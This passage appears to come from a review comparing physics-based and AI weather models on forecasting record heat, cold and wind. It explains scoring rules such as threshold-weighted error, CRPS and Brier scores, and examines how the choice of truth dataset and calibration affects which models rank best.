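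Scoring only observed extremes rewards models for forecasting extremes too often, a problem called the forecaster's dilemma. As a last check for this, Zhang and colleagues selected the cases in which both HRES and the operational GraphCast forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES had smaller errors in these cases too, so its advantage doesn't come only from selecting events by their outcome.

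But the check counts a case only when both models forecast a record, so it leaves out many false alarms. Suppose the old record is 40 °C, HRES forecasts 42 °C, GraphCast forecasts 38 °C and the day reaches 37 °C. HRES is off by five degrees and GraphCast by only one, but the check excludes the case because GraphCast didn't forecast a record. HRES forecasts records more often than the AI models do, so it has more opportunities for false alarms of this kind. The check also uses far fewer cases than there are observed records, and it compares HRES with only one AI model. The precision-recall curves count every false alarm, so the heat curves are better evidence on this point.

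### The conclusion for deterministic models

All the AI models in the study are deterministic. Zhang and colleagues expected probabilistic AI models to have similar trouble with records, because developers train them on the same ERA5 data. They had not tested this, but in June Dumé reported in *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events* (2026) that they were testing it. In October, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues reported in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) that probabilistic AI models clearly beat the IFS ensemble on record heat.

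Zhang and colleagues concluded that HRES still forecasts records better than AI models at nearly all lead times. In slides dated 7 May 2026, they limited this conclusion to deterministic AI models such as GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi.

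## Scores that also count false alarms

The main test in the 2026 study averaged errors over record days only, which leaves out whatever a model forecast on all the other days. Imagine a place with a record of 40 °C, where the temperature reaches 38 °C on nine days and 42 °C on the tenth. A forecast of 42 °C every day has no error on the record day, but it is four degrees too high on the other nine. Its mean squared error over the ten days is

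(9 × 4² + 0²) / 10 = 14.4

A forecast of 38.4 °C every day, the average of the ten temperatures, misses the record by 3.6 degrees. Its mean squared error is

(9 × 0.4² + 3.6²) / 10 = 1.44

The forecast of 42 °C scores better on the record day alone, although its overall error is ten times as large. If people examine forecasts only after a disaster, forecasters benefit from predicting disaster every time. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) gave this problem its name.

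Even the best possible forecast can score worse than a poor one when only extreme outcomes are counted. Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a part that a forecaster could know in advance and an unpredictable part with twice the variance. The best forecast gave the predictable part. An "extremist" forecast added 2.5 standard deviations to it every time. Over all outcomes, the mean squared error was 0.67 for the best forecast and 6.96 for the extremist one. Over the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist forecast had the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12.

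The size of the effect depends on how predictable the weather is. If a share σ² of the variance is unpredictable, then on days that turn out y degrees above normal, the best forecast is on average only

(1 − σ²) × y

degrees above normal. With two-thirds of the variance unpredictable, days that turn out nine degrees above normal have an average forecast of three degrees above normal. With 5% unpredictable, the average forecast is 8.55 degrees above normal, a shortfall of less than half a degree. In the simulations, the best forecast won on the extremes too once predictability was strong.

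The dilemma has limited power to explain HRES's advantage on observed records, because that advantage was largest at short lead times, when the weather is most predictable. HRES's smaller advantage beyond five days is more open to doubt.

### The study's own checks

Zhang and colleagues accept that error on observed records alone should not be the sole criterion. They take the models' similar RMSEs over all weather as a sign that none of the forecasts were artificially inflated. Similar RMSEs rule out extreme inflation, such as forecasting 42 °C every day, but they can't reveal a moderate excess of record forecasts. Heat records made up about one in 1,100 cases in 2020, so if a model issued one false alarm for every real record and was 5 °C too high each time, its overall mean squared error would rise by only about 25/1,100, or 0.02 °C².

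The precision-recall curves are a better answer, and HRES came out ahead on those too. The remaining check used only cases in which both HRES and the operational GraphCast forecast a record. Lerch and colleagues consider it sound in principle to select cases by forecast, because this exposes exaggeration. In the example above, the days with a forecast of 42 °C averaged only 38.4 °C. But requiring both models to forecast a record left out every false alarm that only one of them raised. Robert Taggart's *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) describes it as tempting to compare forecasts only on extremes that forecasters predicted or that occurred, and proposes a score that uses every case.

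### Three scores for the same forecasts

In an October 2026 paper, Biegert and colleagues, including Zhang and Lerch, applied several scores to one set of forecasts. They compared HRES with the operational versions of Pangu-Weather and GraphCast and with Aurora, a newer AI model from Microsoft. They started all four models from ECMWF's operational analysis and checked the forecasts against the same analysis. The forecasts came from 708 start times in 2022, a year that none of the AI models had trained on, and reached 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10 days ahead. The paper used the same definition of a record and the same land area as the 2026 Geneva–KIT study.

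The outcome-weighted squared error is the average of (forecast − truth)² over the cases in which a record occurred, which is the square of the RMSE that Zhang and colleagues used. The forecast that minimises it is the average of the record-breaking outcomes, however unlikely they are. In the example, that forecast is 42 °C every day.

The threshold-weighted squared error, which is Taggart's score, splits the ordinary squared error into a part for values below the record and a part for values above it, and keeps only the part above. Let u be the forecast minus the record and v the truth minus the record. For heat, a case then costs

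- (u − v)² if both the forecast and the truth pass the record (a hit),
- v² if only the truth does (a miss),
- u² − 2uv if only the forecast does (a false alarm),
- 0 if neither does.

In a false alarm v is negative or zero, so the term −2uv adds to the cost. Take a miss and a false alarm that are mirror images, with the forecast and the truth each a distance d from the record on opposite sides. For the miss, v = d and the cost is d². For the false alarm, u = d and v = −d, so the cost is

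d² − 2 × d × (−d) = 3d²

If the record is 40 °C, a forecast of 38 °C on a day that reaches 42 °C receives a penalty of 4, while a forecast of 42 °C on a day that reaches 38 °C receives a penalty of 12. The ordinary squared error is 16 in both cases.

This score therefore has a bias of its own, against forecasting records. Suppose the record is 40 °C and a day will reach 42 °C with probability p and 38 °C otherwise. A forecast of 42 °C has an average penalty of 12(1 − p) and any forecast up to 40 °C has one of 4p, so forecasting 42 °C is better than staying at or below the record only if p is above three-quarters. The best forecast is the mean, 38 + 4p, which exceeds the record only if p is above one-half. Records are seldom that likely several days ahead, so a model that hardly ever forecasts one will score well. Biegert and colleagues acknowledge that the score arguably favours AI models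 trained on squared error. They add that the three-to-one ratio between the penalties is a by-product of the mathematics and does not reflect how much harm false alarms and misses do in practice.

The third score tries to remove the effect of training. *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* introduced its basic form, the potential CRPS, where CRPS stands for continuous ranked probability score. A statistical procedure takes a model's forecasts for one cell and lead time, looks at what the weather did after each, and turns every single-valued forecast into a set of outcomes with probabilities. Its only constraint is that a higher forecast may never lower the probability of exceeding any given temperature. The CRPS then measures how far those probabilities were from what happened:

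CRPS = ∫ ( F(z) − 1{y ≤ z} )² dz

F(z) is the forecast probability that the value will be at most z, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the true value y was at most z and 0 otherwise. The threshold-weighted version integrates only over values beyond the record.

Suppose the procedure turns a forecast into a 30% chance of 42 °C and a 70% chance of 38 °C. F is then 0.7 between the 40 °C record and 42 °C. If the day reaches 42 °C, the score is 2 × 0.7² = 0.98, and if it reaches 38 °C, the score is 2 × 0.3² = 0.18. The score's inventors call it "potential" because the procedure corrects each model's systematic errors before scoring. A model that forecast 39 °C before every day of 42 °C and 36 °C before every day of 38 °C would therefore get a perfect score without ever forecasting a record.

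### Misses and false alarms in 2022

HRES generally had the lowest outcome-weighted error for heat, cold and wind, and Pangu-Weather had the highest. This reproduces the main finding of the 2026 study in another year. On the threshold-weighted error, HRES was considerably worse than all three AI models at longer lead times, and Aurora was generally best. On the recalibrated score, HRES was best at short lead times but not consistently best after that. Aurora and GraphCast beat it on cold records at medium and long lead times, Aurora had the best score for heat at day 10, and the differences for wind shrank as lead time increased.

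Counts of hits, misses and false alarms explain most of the disagreement. The miss rate is the share of real records that a model failed to forecast, and the false alarm ratio is the share of its record forecasts that were wrong. The frequency bias is the number of record forecasts divided by the number of real records. The table combines all five lead times, and its last column gives the share of each model's threshold-weighted error that came from false alarms.

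| Record | Model | Miss rate | False alarm ratio | Frequency bias | Error from false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | HRES | 46.9% | 65.1% | 1.52 | 85.7% |
| Heat | Pangu-Weather | 81.6% | 49.8% | 0.37 | 31.1% |
| Heat | GraphCast | 69.9% | 49.8% | 0.60 | 58.8% |
| Heat | Aurora | 73.2% | 29.4% | 0.38 | 19.3% |
| Cold | HRES | 48.7% | 45.7% | 0.94 | 65.1% |
| Cold | Pangu-Weather | 94.5% | 42.6% | 0.10 | 8.6% |
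| Cold | GraphCast | 69.7% | 37.1% | 0.48 | 35.2% |
| Cold | Aurora | 64.7% | 22.3% | 0.45 | 10.0% |
| Wind | HRES | 62.3% | 62.1% | 0.99 | 77.4% |
| Wind | Pangu-Weather | 95.8% | 76.5% | 0.18 | 28.2% |
| Wind | GraphCast | 91.3% | 68.1% | 0.27 | 33.1% |
| Wind | Aurora | 90.2% | 36.0% | 0.15 | 5.7% |

For every 100 heat records that occurred, HRES forecast 152, of which 53 were right and 99 were false alarms. GraphCast forecast 60, half of them right. Aurora forecast 38 and got 27 right. Compared with GraphCast, HRES correctly forecast 23 more records but gave 69 more false alarms, or three for each extra record. That ratio was lower for cold, at a little over one, and for wind, at about one and a half.

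The threshold-weighted error heavily penalizes HRES's 99 false alarms, which the outcome-weighted error ignores. A model can therefore get a low threshold-weighted error largely by forecasting few records. Pangu-Weather missed about 95% of cold and wind records, yet at longer lead times it frequently had a lower threshold-weighted error than both HRES and GraphCast.

The same counts yield another common measure, the critical success index, which treats every miss and every false alarm alike:

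index = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms)

HRES scores highest on this index, calculated from the table, for all three kinds of record. For heat, HRES scores 0.27, Aurora 0.24 and GraphCast 0.23. In the same order, the scores are 0.36, 0.32 and 0.26 for cold, and 0.23, 0.09 and 0.07 for wind. The index favours frequent forecasting. At a score of 0.27, an extra record forecast improves the index if it has more than about a 21% chance of being right, whereas the threshold-weighted error in the earlier example required more than 50%. The ranking therefore depends on how likely a record must be before a model should forecast it.

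The heat figures are again the most reliable, because the old records come from ERA5 while the forecasts are checked against ECMWF's operational analysis. Pangu-Weather never trained on that analysis, so the mismatch between datasets is probably part of the reason it forecasts so few cold and wind records. It can't be the whole reason, because GraphCast did train on the analysis and still missed 91% of wind records. Biegert and colleagues point out that checking against this analysis also arguably gives HRES a slight advantage.

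Two of the AI models may have had an advantage from their training data. Aurora's included 2018–2020 and GraphCast's ran to 2021, so some of the 2022 "records" may not have been records relative to that data. Biegert and colleagues doubt that this affected their conclusions much. Pangu-Weather, whose training data stopped in 2017, did worst of the three on records, but it was also generally the weakest on ordinary weather.

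HRES's advantage on observed heat records depended on the region. When Biegert and colleagues added the oceans and Antarctica, Aurora had smaller errors than HRES on those records at every lead time. HRES had forecast about 50% more heat records than occurred, but with the added regions it forecast only 36% of the true number. HRES still had the lowest outcome-weighted error for cold and wind records.

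### Similar information, different calibration

Two models can know equally well which days will be hot and still differ in how hot they say those days will be. To separate the two, Biegert and colleagues split the threshold-weighted error into three terms:

score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration

Uncertainty is the score of a constant forecast equal to the average outcome. Discrimination is how much the model's forecasts improve on that score after the best possible recalibration, so it measures how much information they contain. Miscalibration is how much worse the raw forecasts score than the recalibrated ones. If the constant forecast scores 10, the recalibrated forecasts 4 and the raw forecasts 7, then discrimination is 6, miscalibration is 3, and the raw forecasts' score is 10 − 6 + 3 = 7.

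Discrimination fell with lead time, as expected, and was similar for all four models, though Pangu-Weather's was consistently the lowest. The models differed mainly in miscalibration. HRES's miscalibration rose steeply with lead time and became much larger than any AI model's, while Aurora generally had the least.

This suggests that the AI models raised their forecasts as a record approached, but often not enough to exceed the previous record.

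Calling HRES "miscalibrated" can mislead, because even a perfect physics-based model can be miscalibrated in this sense. Suppose that, ten days ahead, every day has a 30% chance of 42 °C and a 70% chance of 38 °C, and nothing in the starting state separates the hot days from the others. A perfect physics-based model would forecast 42 °C on 30% of days, which is the right number of records. But the days for which it forecast 42 °C would average 39.2 °C, so the decomposition would count those forecasts as 2.8 degrees too high. A constant forecast of 39.2 °C would count as perfectly calibrated but would never forecast a record. Neither forecast contains any information about which days will be hot. Biegert and colleagues note that there may be no reason for a forecast meant to show one possible course of the weather to meet this definition of calibration.

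The finding of similar information seems to conflict with the precision-recall curves, on which HRES beat GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi at every lead time. This is probably partly because the two papers corrected forecasts differently. Zhang and colleagues shifted all of a model's forecasts by the same multiple of their standard deviation everywhere. The recalibration is fitted separately to each cell and lead time and can stretch high forecasts more than low ones. If an AI model runs three degrees too cool in one region and one degree too cool in another, local recalibration can correct both errors, but a common shift can't. The two papers also tested different years and some different models.

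### The 2020 forecasts after recalibration

Biegert and colleagues had applied the recalibrated score to forecasts for 2020 in a June 2026 paper that Zhang did not co-write. They compared the four models from the original study at 702 start times between 1 January and 16 December. The records covered 1979 to 2019, the training years of the GraphCast version used for 2020. They scored every model against ERA5 over the whole globe, including the oceans.

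For monthly records, GraphCast beat HRES on temperature, wind, sea-level pressure and 24-hour rainfall, for every type of record and at every lead time. FuXi was generally close to GraphCast or ahead of it, and Pangu-Weather was competitive mainly for wind and record low pressure. The rankings barely changed between moderate thresholds and records, so the AI models showed no special weakness once the threshold passed the historical maximum.

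GraphCast won most clearly on rainfall, which Zhang and colleagues left out. It had the best score at all lead times, and its advantage over HRES was particularly large at short ones. (Pangu-Weather does not forecast rainfall.) But ERA5's rainfall is largely model output, and GraphCast had trained on it. Recalibration can remove a steady difference between HRES's rainfall and ERA5's, but not differences that vary from day to day. The result is therefore good evidence that GraphCast can predict ERA5's rainfall, but weaker evidence that it can predict the rainfall that gauges measure.

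The comparison used a 1.5-degree grid. Each cell covers 36 of the 0.25-degree cells in the original study, so averaging partly smooths out local peaks in heat or wind. Biegert and colleagues warn that the coarser grid may remove information, and more from some models than from others. HRES could lose the most fine detail because it runs on a 9 km grid.

A larger concern is that Biegert and colleagues fitted the recalibration to the same 2020 forecasts and outcomes that they then scored. That year had 28,490 heat-record cases at about a third of the 29,040 grid points, or an average of roughly three at each of those points. They therefore estimated how a model's forecasts relate to records from about three cases per point, often probably from a single heatwave, and scored the result on those same cases. If a model's highest forecast of the year fell on the hottest day, the recalibration could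 assign that day's exact temperature to the forecast, leaving no error. Every model benefits from this, so it need not distort the ranking, but it makes all the forecasts look more useful than they would have been at the time.

Biegert and colleagues tested this by fitting the recalibration to 2018–2019 and applying it to 2020, for HRES and Pangu-Weather. For the top 1% of values, the ranking stayed mostly the same, although the one-day score for sea-level pressure became about six times worse. The test could not separate the models on records, because the procedure gives probability only to values in the data it was fitted to and so puts the chance of a new record at zero. A record broken by two degrees then gives every model a penalty of exactly two points, whatever it forecast. The AI models' forecasts do contain information about records when recalibrated in hindsight, but a forecaster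 could not have used it in 2020 with this procedure.

The margins at individual places were also small. For the top 1% of values, FuXi had the best score in 28.2% of combinations of place, variable and lead time, GraphCast in 26.3% and HRES in 19.3%. In 93.5% of combinations, no model was significantly better than all the others. In another 3.4%, every available AI model significantly beat HRES.

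Unequal truth data can't explain the result. When Biegert and colleagues scored the operational models against ECMWF's analysis instead of ERA5, GraphCast still generally beat HRES on records, though this version had trained on data that included 2020. Pangu-Weather, which had not trained on 2020 data, beat HRES mainly on wind and record low pressure. Biegert and colleagues think their findings most likely differ from those of Zhang and colleagues because their score measures something different. They also take their result as a sign that probabilistic AI models should outperform physics-based ensembles on extremes.

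### An earlier win for GraphCast

The choice of score can't explain every conflict, because one earlier study also selected cases by outcome and still found an advantage for GraphCast. Olivetti and Messori (2024), in *Do data-driven models beat numerical models in forecasting weather extremes?*, compared 2020 forecasts from HRES with those from the operational GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, on a 1.5-degree grid with ERA5 as the truth. On the most extreme 5% of values worldwide, GraphCast significantly outperformed HRES for heat, cold and wind at most lead times. Pangu-Weather performed more like HRES, but fell behind it on heat and wind at longer lead times.

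Those extremes were far less unusual than records. The top 5% includes about 35 of the 702 cases at an average grid point. For the global and regional scores, Olivetti and Messori also pooled all places before setting the threshold. The hottest 5% of temperatures on Earth come mostly from places that are always hot, where they may be normal. Forecasting such a day doesn't require a model to go beyond its training data.

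The AI models' advantage weakened as the extremes became rarer. They did noticeably worse on the most extreme 1% of cold cases than on the most extreme 5%, although Olivetti and Messori caution that more of the 1% may come from Antarctica, where the models did poorly. HRES mostly did better on hot extremes in Europe, North America and East Asia, while the AI models were strongest in the tropics. HRES also reproduced the range of ERA5's extremes best overall. In North America, the AI models underestimated the highest temperatures by about 2 °C on average.

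Olivetti and Messori found that the AI models did best relative to HRES in the first few days of a forecast. In the original study, Zhang and colleagues found them furthest behind on records over those same days. Scoring HRES against ERA5 probably explains some of the difference, since it penalises HRES most at the start of a forecast. But the difference also fits the idea that records pose a difficulty at short range that ordinary extremes do not.

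The same two researchers and three colleagues later reviewed 73 peer-reviewed papers on the question. Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, conclude that AI models mostly do better on temperature extremes of a kind found in their training data, but that physics-based models still do better on records. Only a handful of the papers dealt with records, and the study by Zhang and colleagues was the most comprehensive. The formal review excluded preprints, where several of the contrary results have appeared.

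Messori and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to how rare the events are, which score a study uses and which data it treats as the truth. In one study they cite of winds over California, AI models were only comparable to HRES when judged against weather station measurements, and clearly worse than a high-resolution regional physics-based model. Messori and colleagues recommend that future comparisons start all models from the same conditions, report records separately from milder extremes, and use a reference independent of every model, such as station measurements.

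## Ensemble forecasts of record heat

In October 2026, two groups published tests of whether probabilistic AI models also perform poorly on records. Zhang and colleagues had expected that they would, but Biegert and colleagues' results for recalibrated single forecasts suggested otherwise. Wessel and colleagues tested two AI ensembles on heat, and both clearly beat the IFS ensemble. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, also tested cold and wind, and the AI ensembles did well on cold but less consistently on wind.

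### How the AI ensembles produce a range of outcomes

Wessel and colleagues tested two models from Google DeepMind. GenCast, whose operational version they call WeatherGen, is a diffusion model. It starts from random noise and refines it in several passes into a plausible state of the atmosphere 12 hours ahead, then repeats the process from that state. Different noise produces a different forecast, so running the model many times gives an ensemble.

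The other model is FGN, which Google operates as WeatherNext 2. Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) explain in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* that FGN draws 32 random numbers at every six-hour step, which slightly change how the network processes the current weather. Four separately trained networks each supply a quarter of the ensemble members, to reflect uncertainty about the model itself. FGN needs only one pass per step, so it produces a 15-day forecast eight times as fast as GenCast, although it is larger and takes twice as many steps.

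FGN's training minimises the CRPS. For a large ensemble, this score equals

CRPS = (average distance of members from the truth) − ½ × (average distance between two members)

On the earlier example day, 30 °C and 40 °C are equally likely. If every member forecasts 35 °C, each is wrong by 5 °C whichever temperature occurs, and the members don't differ from each other, so the CRPS is 5 °C. If half the members forecast 30 °C and half forecast 40 °C, the average error is still 5 °C, but two members picked at random also differ by 5 °C on average. The CRPS subtracts half of that difference, which brings it down to 2.5 °C. Training on squared error therefore pushes a network towards 35 °C, while training on the CRPS rewards it for keeping 40 °C among the possible outcomes.

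Google DeepMind trained both models on ERA5 and then fine-tuned them on HRES-fc0. Neither was trained on data from 2022, the test year. The GenCast forecasts for each year came from a version fine-tuned on data from before that year, and Van Velthoven and colleagues report that the archived WeatherNext 2 forecasts for 2022 came from a version trained through 2021. However, Alet and colleagues used 2022 to check their design choices while developing FGN, which may have given it a small advantage that year.

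### The test on 2022 temperatures

Wessel and colleagues compared 56 WeatherGen members and 64 WeatherNext 2 members with the 50 members of the IFS ensemble. The forecasts started at 00 UTC each day in 2022 and predicted two-metre temperature over land on a 0.25-degree grid, 12 to 120 hours ahead. The main comparison used HRES-fc0 as the ground truth for all three ensembles.

The old records are ERA5 maxima from 1979–2017 for each cell and calendar month, as in the original study. Here, however, each hour of the day has its own maximum, so record-warm nights count too. This affects the 72-hour results, which are always for 00 UTC, when it is night over 63.5% of the world's land.

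The records stop at 2017, but the models' training data continued to 2021, so in some places it already included values higher than the new highs. Even in an unchanging climate, this would be true of about one in eleven of the cells and months with a new high.

Weather services rarely issue raw ensemble output, so Wessel and colleagues also tested a statistically corrected IFS ensemble. For each grid cell and lead time, they used forecasts from 2018 and 2019 to fit

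corrected mean = a + b × ensemble mean + seasonal adjustment

corrected variance = c + d × ensemble variance

and then drew 51 values from a normal distribution with that mean and variance. If the ensemble usually runs a degree too cool in some valley, and its members lie too close together, the correction raises the forecast and widens the range.

The Brier score measures how well a forecast predicts whether an event will occur:

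Brier score = (forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. A forecast that gives a record a 30% chance scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 if the record occurs and 0.3² = 0.09 if it does not. A 10% forecast scores 0.81 and 0.01, respectively. Lower scores are better. The average covers every case, so false alarms count as well as misses. *GenCast* (2023) had already used this kind of score to compare the original model with the IFS ensemble on high and low temperatures, but with percentile thresholds.

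The table gives the reduction in each score relative to the raw IFS ensemble, 72 hours ahead.

| Forecast | CRPS, all temperatures | Brier score, hottest 10% | Brier score, records |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext 2 | 25% | 23% | 24% |
| WeatherGen | 17% | 16% | 21% |
| Corrected IFS | 14% | 11% | 14% |

WeatherNext 2 keeps its advantage over the physics-based IFS ensemble in the last column, and WeatherGen's grows. These advantages should shrink there if the AI ensembles had particular trouble beyond the historical maximum. On the threshold-weighted CRPS, which also accounts for how far temperatures passed the record, WeatherNext 2's advantage stays at 22–24% for all thresholds and WeatherGen's rises from 16% to 20%. This does not prove that the AI models extrapolate well, because the IFS ensemble may also get worse on records, but any weakness in extrapolating was too small to put the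 AI models behind it.

For records, a simple correction to the IFS ensemble achieved more than half of WeatherNext 2's improvement over the raw IFS. In the table, WeatherNext 2's Brier score is 76% of the raw IFS score, WeatherGen's is 79% and the corrected IFS's is 86%. The AI models' scores were still about 12% and 8% lower than the corrected IFS's. The two models significantly beat the corrected IFS in 279 of 280 comparisons across two scores, seven thresholds and ten lead times.

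For the hottest 1% of temperatures, the AI models' advantage over the raw IFS fell from about 30% at 12 hours to 14–18% at 120 hours. For records forecast 72 hours ahead, WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score by more than 30% in Asia but by only 9–12% in Australia and the southern hemisphere outside the tropics, where WeatherGen improved it by only 1–2%.

### Missed records and reliable probabilities

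An ensemble misses a record completely when the actual temperature is higher than every member's forecast. Depending on lead time, this happened for 39–45% of records with the raw IFS ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2, 11–21% for WeatherGen and 9–16% for the corrected IFS.

Even a perfect ensemble would miss some records in this way. Across all weather, the true value should exceed all 50 members in one case out of 51 (2%), and all 64 members in one case out of 65 (1.5%). The share is higher among records because they tend to fall on days that turned out hotter than expected. The AI models' larger ensembles can explain very little of the gap, since the difference between 2% and 1.5% is small.

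The main reason is probably that the IFS members were too close together. In a well-calibrated ensemble, the spread is about as large as the typical error of the ensemble mean. The IFS ensemble's spread was only 65–70% of that error at short lead times and about 88% at 120 hours. Actual temperatures were also above every member's forecast far more often than below every member's forecast.

Counting misses has the same weakness as scoring only record days, since an ensemble can avoid misses by forecasting a very wide range. Wessel and colleagues therefore compared the number of records that occurred with the number expected from the forecast probabilities. If an ensemble gives a 10% chance of a record in each of 1,000 cases, the expected number is 100. If 148 occur, the observed-to-forecast ratio is 1.48.

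The raw IFS ensemble had that ratio 72 hours ahead, so it gave records too little probability. WeatherNext 2 had a ratio of about 0.97, and WeatherGen's was slightly lower. The corrected IFS had a ratio of 0.72, so only 72 records occurred for every 100 it implied. The corrected ensemble matched the AI models on misses partly by giving records too much probability. Wessel and colleagues suggest that the normal distribution has too heavy a tail for record temperatures.

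A ratio near 1 can occur despite errors, because too much probability in one region can cancel too little in another. But the AI models also had better Brier scores, which such cancelling can't improve. When records occurred, the AI models' forecasts of how far temperatures would exceed the previous record were also reliable.

### London, Paris and Brussels in July 2022

On 19 July 2022, during the heatwave when the United Kingdom first reached 40 °C, London, Paris and Brussels broke their 1979–2017 records at 12 UTC. Wessel and colleagues compared forecasts for that hour, using HRES-fc0 as the truth.

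The London forecasts issued 108 hours ahead, at 00 UTC on 15 July, were similar for all the models. As the day approached, the IFS members converged on a temperature that was too low, and in the forecasts issued 36 and 12 hours ahead, all 50 were below the actual temperature. A forecaster using only the raw IFS ensemble would have become more confident in the wrong value. The AI ensembles, particularly WeatherGen, still gave substantial probability to temperatures near the actual one.

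All the models captured the heat in Paris, but the AI ensembles converged on the right temperature earlier. WeatherNext 2 also gave a much narrower range at short lead times. In Brussels, the AI models' early forecasts were too hot but their later ones were not, while both the raw and the corrected IFS were too cool at every lead time shown.

The forecasts for the three cities illustrate how the ensembles behaved, but they add little statistical evidence because a single heatwave covered all three. The Brussels forecasts show that an AI ensemble can overestimate a record temperature as well as underestimate it.

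### ERA5, HRES-fc0 and weather stations

The ranking depends on which dataset is used as the truth. ERA5 contains 622,799 record cases for 2022 and HRES-fc0 contains 795,818, although both counts take the previous records from ERA5. Only 317,268 cases appear in both, which is 51% of the ERA5 records, 40% of the HRES-fc0 records and 29% of all cases that either dataset counts as a record. Many of the others fall on similar days or in nearby cells, so the two datasets often show the same heatwave with slightly different boundaries.

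HRES's finer grid represents mountains and coasts in more detail, and HRES-fc0 has many more extremes there. It is also cooler than ERA5 over much of the tropics and warmer over parts of the Arctic and the northern mid-latitudes.

When Wessel and colleagues used ERA5 as the truth, the operational AI models lost much of their advantage. They still missed fewer records than the IFS ensemble. Their Brier scores for records were also better than the ensemble's at 84 hours, when it is daytime over most land, but worse at 72 hours. Most of the AI models' deficit came from records found only in HRES-fc0. The AI models gave these records higher probabilities than the IFS did, which improved their scores against HRES-fc0 but counted as false alarms against ERA5.

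The original GenCast, trained only on ERA5, showed the opposite pattern in 2020. It clearly beat the IFS ensemble on records when scored against ERA5 but did worst of all the models when scored against HRES-fc0. An AI model learns the quirks of its training dataset along with the weather, so it tends to score better against that dataset.

Wessel and colleagues consider HRES-fc0 the more reliable of the two, because it comes from a newer and finer model that uses more observations. To get a more independent answer, they turned to measurements from 5,778 weather stations and defined records from each station's own history. The operational AI models won again:

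| Forecast | Brier score for station records, 72 hours | Brier score for station records, 84 hours |
|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext 2 | 10% better than raw IFS | 19% better than raw IFS |
| WeatherGen | 7% better than raw IFS | 16% better than raw IFS |

This is the strongest evidence in the study, since neither AI model trained directly on these measurements. It is not fully independent, because ECMWF uses the station data to produce both ERA5 and HRES-fc0. The advantage at 72 hours is also less than half the advantage against HRES-fc0, so part of the larger figure probably reflects how well the AI models had learned that dataset.

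The ensembles still have much room for improvement at weather stations, where 50–52% of records were higher than every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the IFS. A forecast for a grid cell about 28 km across can't capture every local peak that a thermometer measures.

Wessel and colleagues also adjusted the Brier scores for cases where one dataset shows an extreme and the other does not. The AI models then scored best whichever dataset was treated as the truth. But at the highest thresholds, the datasets disagree so often that the adjusted scores are only a rough guide.

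The choice of reference dataset also matters for the single-value models in the original study. Van Velthoven and colleagues took the heat records that ERA5 shows for 2020 and scored the same two-day forecasts against each dataset. They used a coarser 1.5-degree grid and records from 1979–2019. The table gives the RMSE.

| Model | ERA5 as truth | HRES-fc0 as truth |
|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 K | 0.87 K |
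| GraphCast | 1.42 K | 1.40 K |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 K | 1.42 K |
| FuXi | 1.42 K | 1.49 K |

On this coarser grid, the main comparison by Zhang and colleagues, which uses a different truth dataset for HRES than for the AI models, would give errors of 0.87 K for HRES and 1.42–1.48 K for the AI models. HRES also has a lower error than the AI models when all are scored against HRES-fc0, but a clearly higher one when all are scored against ERA5. The same reversal occurred for cold records. For wind records, HRES had the lowest error whichever dataset supplied the records or the truth, so its advantage is harder to attribute to the choice of data.

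### Cold, wind and larger record margins

Wessel and colleagues studied only heat, and only in one year. Van Velthoven and colleagues used the same year but added cold and wind, and extended the lead times to ten days. They compared the IFS ensemble with four AI ensembles: WeatherNext 2, GenCast-mini (a small version of GenCast), ArchesWeatherGen and U-Cast. Their records covered 1979–2021, which removes most of the problem of AI models having trained on later extremes. Their main comparison used ERA5 as the truth, again on a 1.5-degree grid.

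Two days ahead, all four AI models had a lower threshold-weighted CRPS than the IFS ensemble on temperature records, by 18–34% for heat and 34–41% for cold. Ten days ahead, the advantage fell to 2–10% for heat and 9–17% for cold. On wind records two days ahead, three of the AI models scored 16–19% better than the IFS ensemble, but GenCast-mini scored 29% worse.

Much of the improvement on heat came from fewer false alarms rather than from better forecasts of the records themselves. For WeatherNext 2 two days ahead, about 99% of the improvement came from cases without a record. When records did occur, its ordinary CRPS was 3% worse than that of the IFS ensemble. For the other three AI models, cases without a record accounted for 54–58% of the improvement.

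This seems to conflict with Wessel and colleagues' finding that WeatherNext 2 missed far fewer records than the IFS. The different truth datasets probably explain part of the discrepancy, since Google DeepMind had fine-tuned WeatherNext 2 on HRES-fc0. The coarser grid and the different definition of a record may also contribute.

Van Velthoven and colleagues then raised the threshold beyond the old record, in steps based on how much the monthly extreme varies from year to year. For example, if the record is 40 °C and the standard deviation of the monthly maximum is 1.5 °C, two standard deviations beyond the record is 43 °C. At two standard deviations, the AI models' advantage in forecasting heat two days ahead grew to 55–62%.

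The size of WeatherNext 2's advantage is misleading as evidence that it can extrapolate. Only 28 combinations of grid cell and time passed the threshold, and some were probably in the same heatwave. The IFS ensemble implied about eight times as many, so it scored worse mainly because of false alarms. On the 28 cases, WeatherNext 2's CRPS was 18% worse than the IFS's. Some of the false alarms may have occurred because the old records come from ERA5, whose typical temperatures differ from those of the IFS.

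The results for record cold are more favorable to the AI models. On 203 cases at least two standard deviations beyond the old record, WeatherNext 2 had an average threshold-weighted CRPS of 0.38 K, about half the IFS ensemble's 0.74 K. All four AI models scored better than the IFS on these cases in forecasts made two days ahead. For wind records of that size ten days ahead, WeatherNext 2 and U-Cast scored about 5% worse than the IFS, while ArchesWeatherGen still scored better.

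When forecasts were scored against HRES-fc0, the three AI models trained only on ERA5 generally did worse than the IFS at the heat-record threshold, but most of them did better than it as the margin above the record grew.

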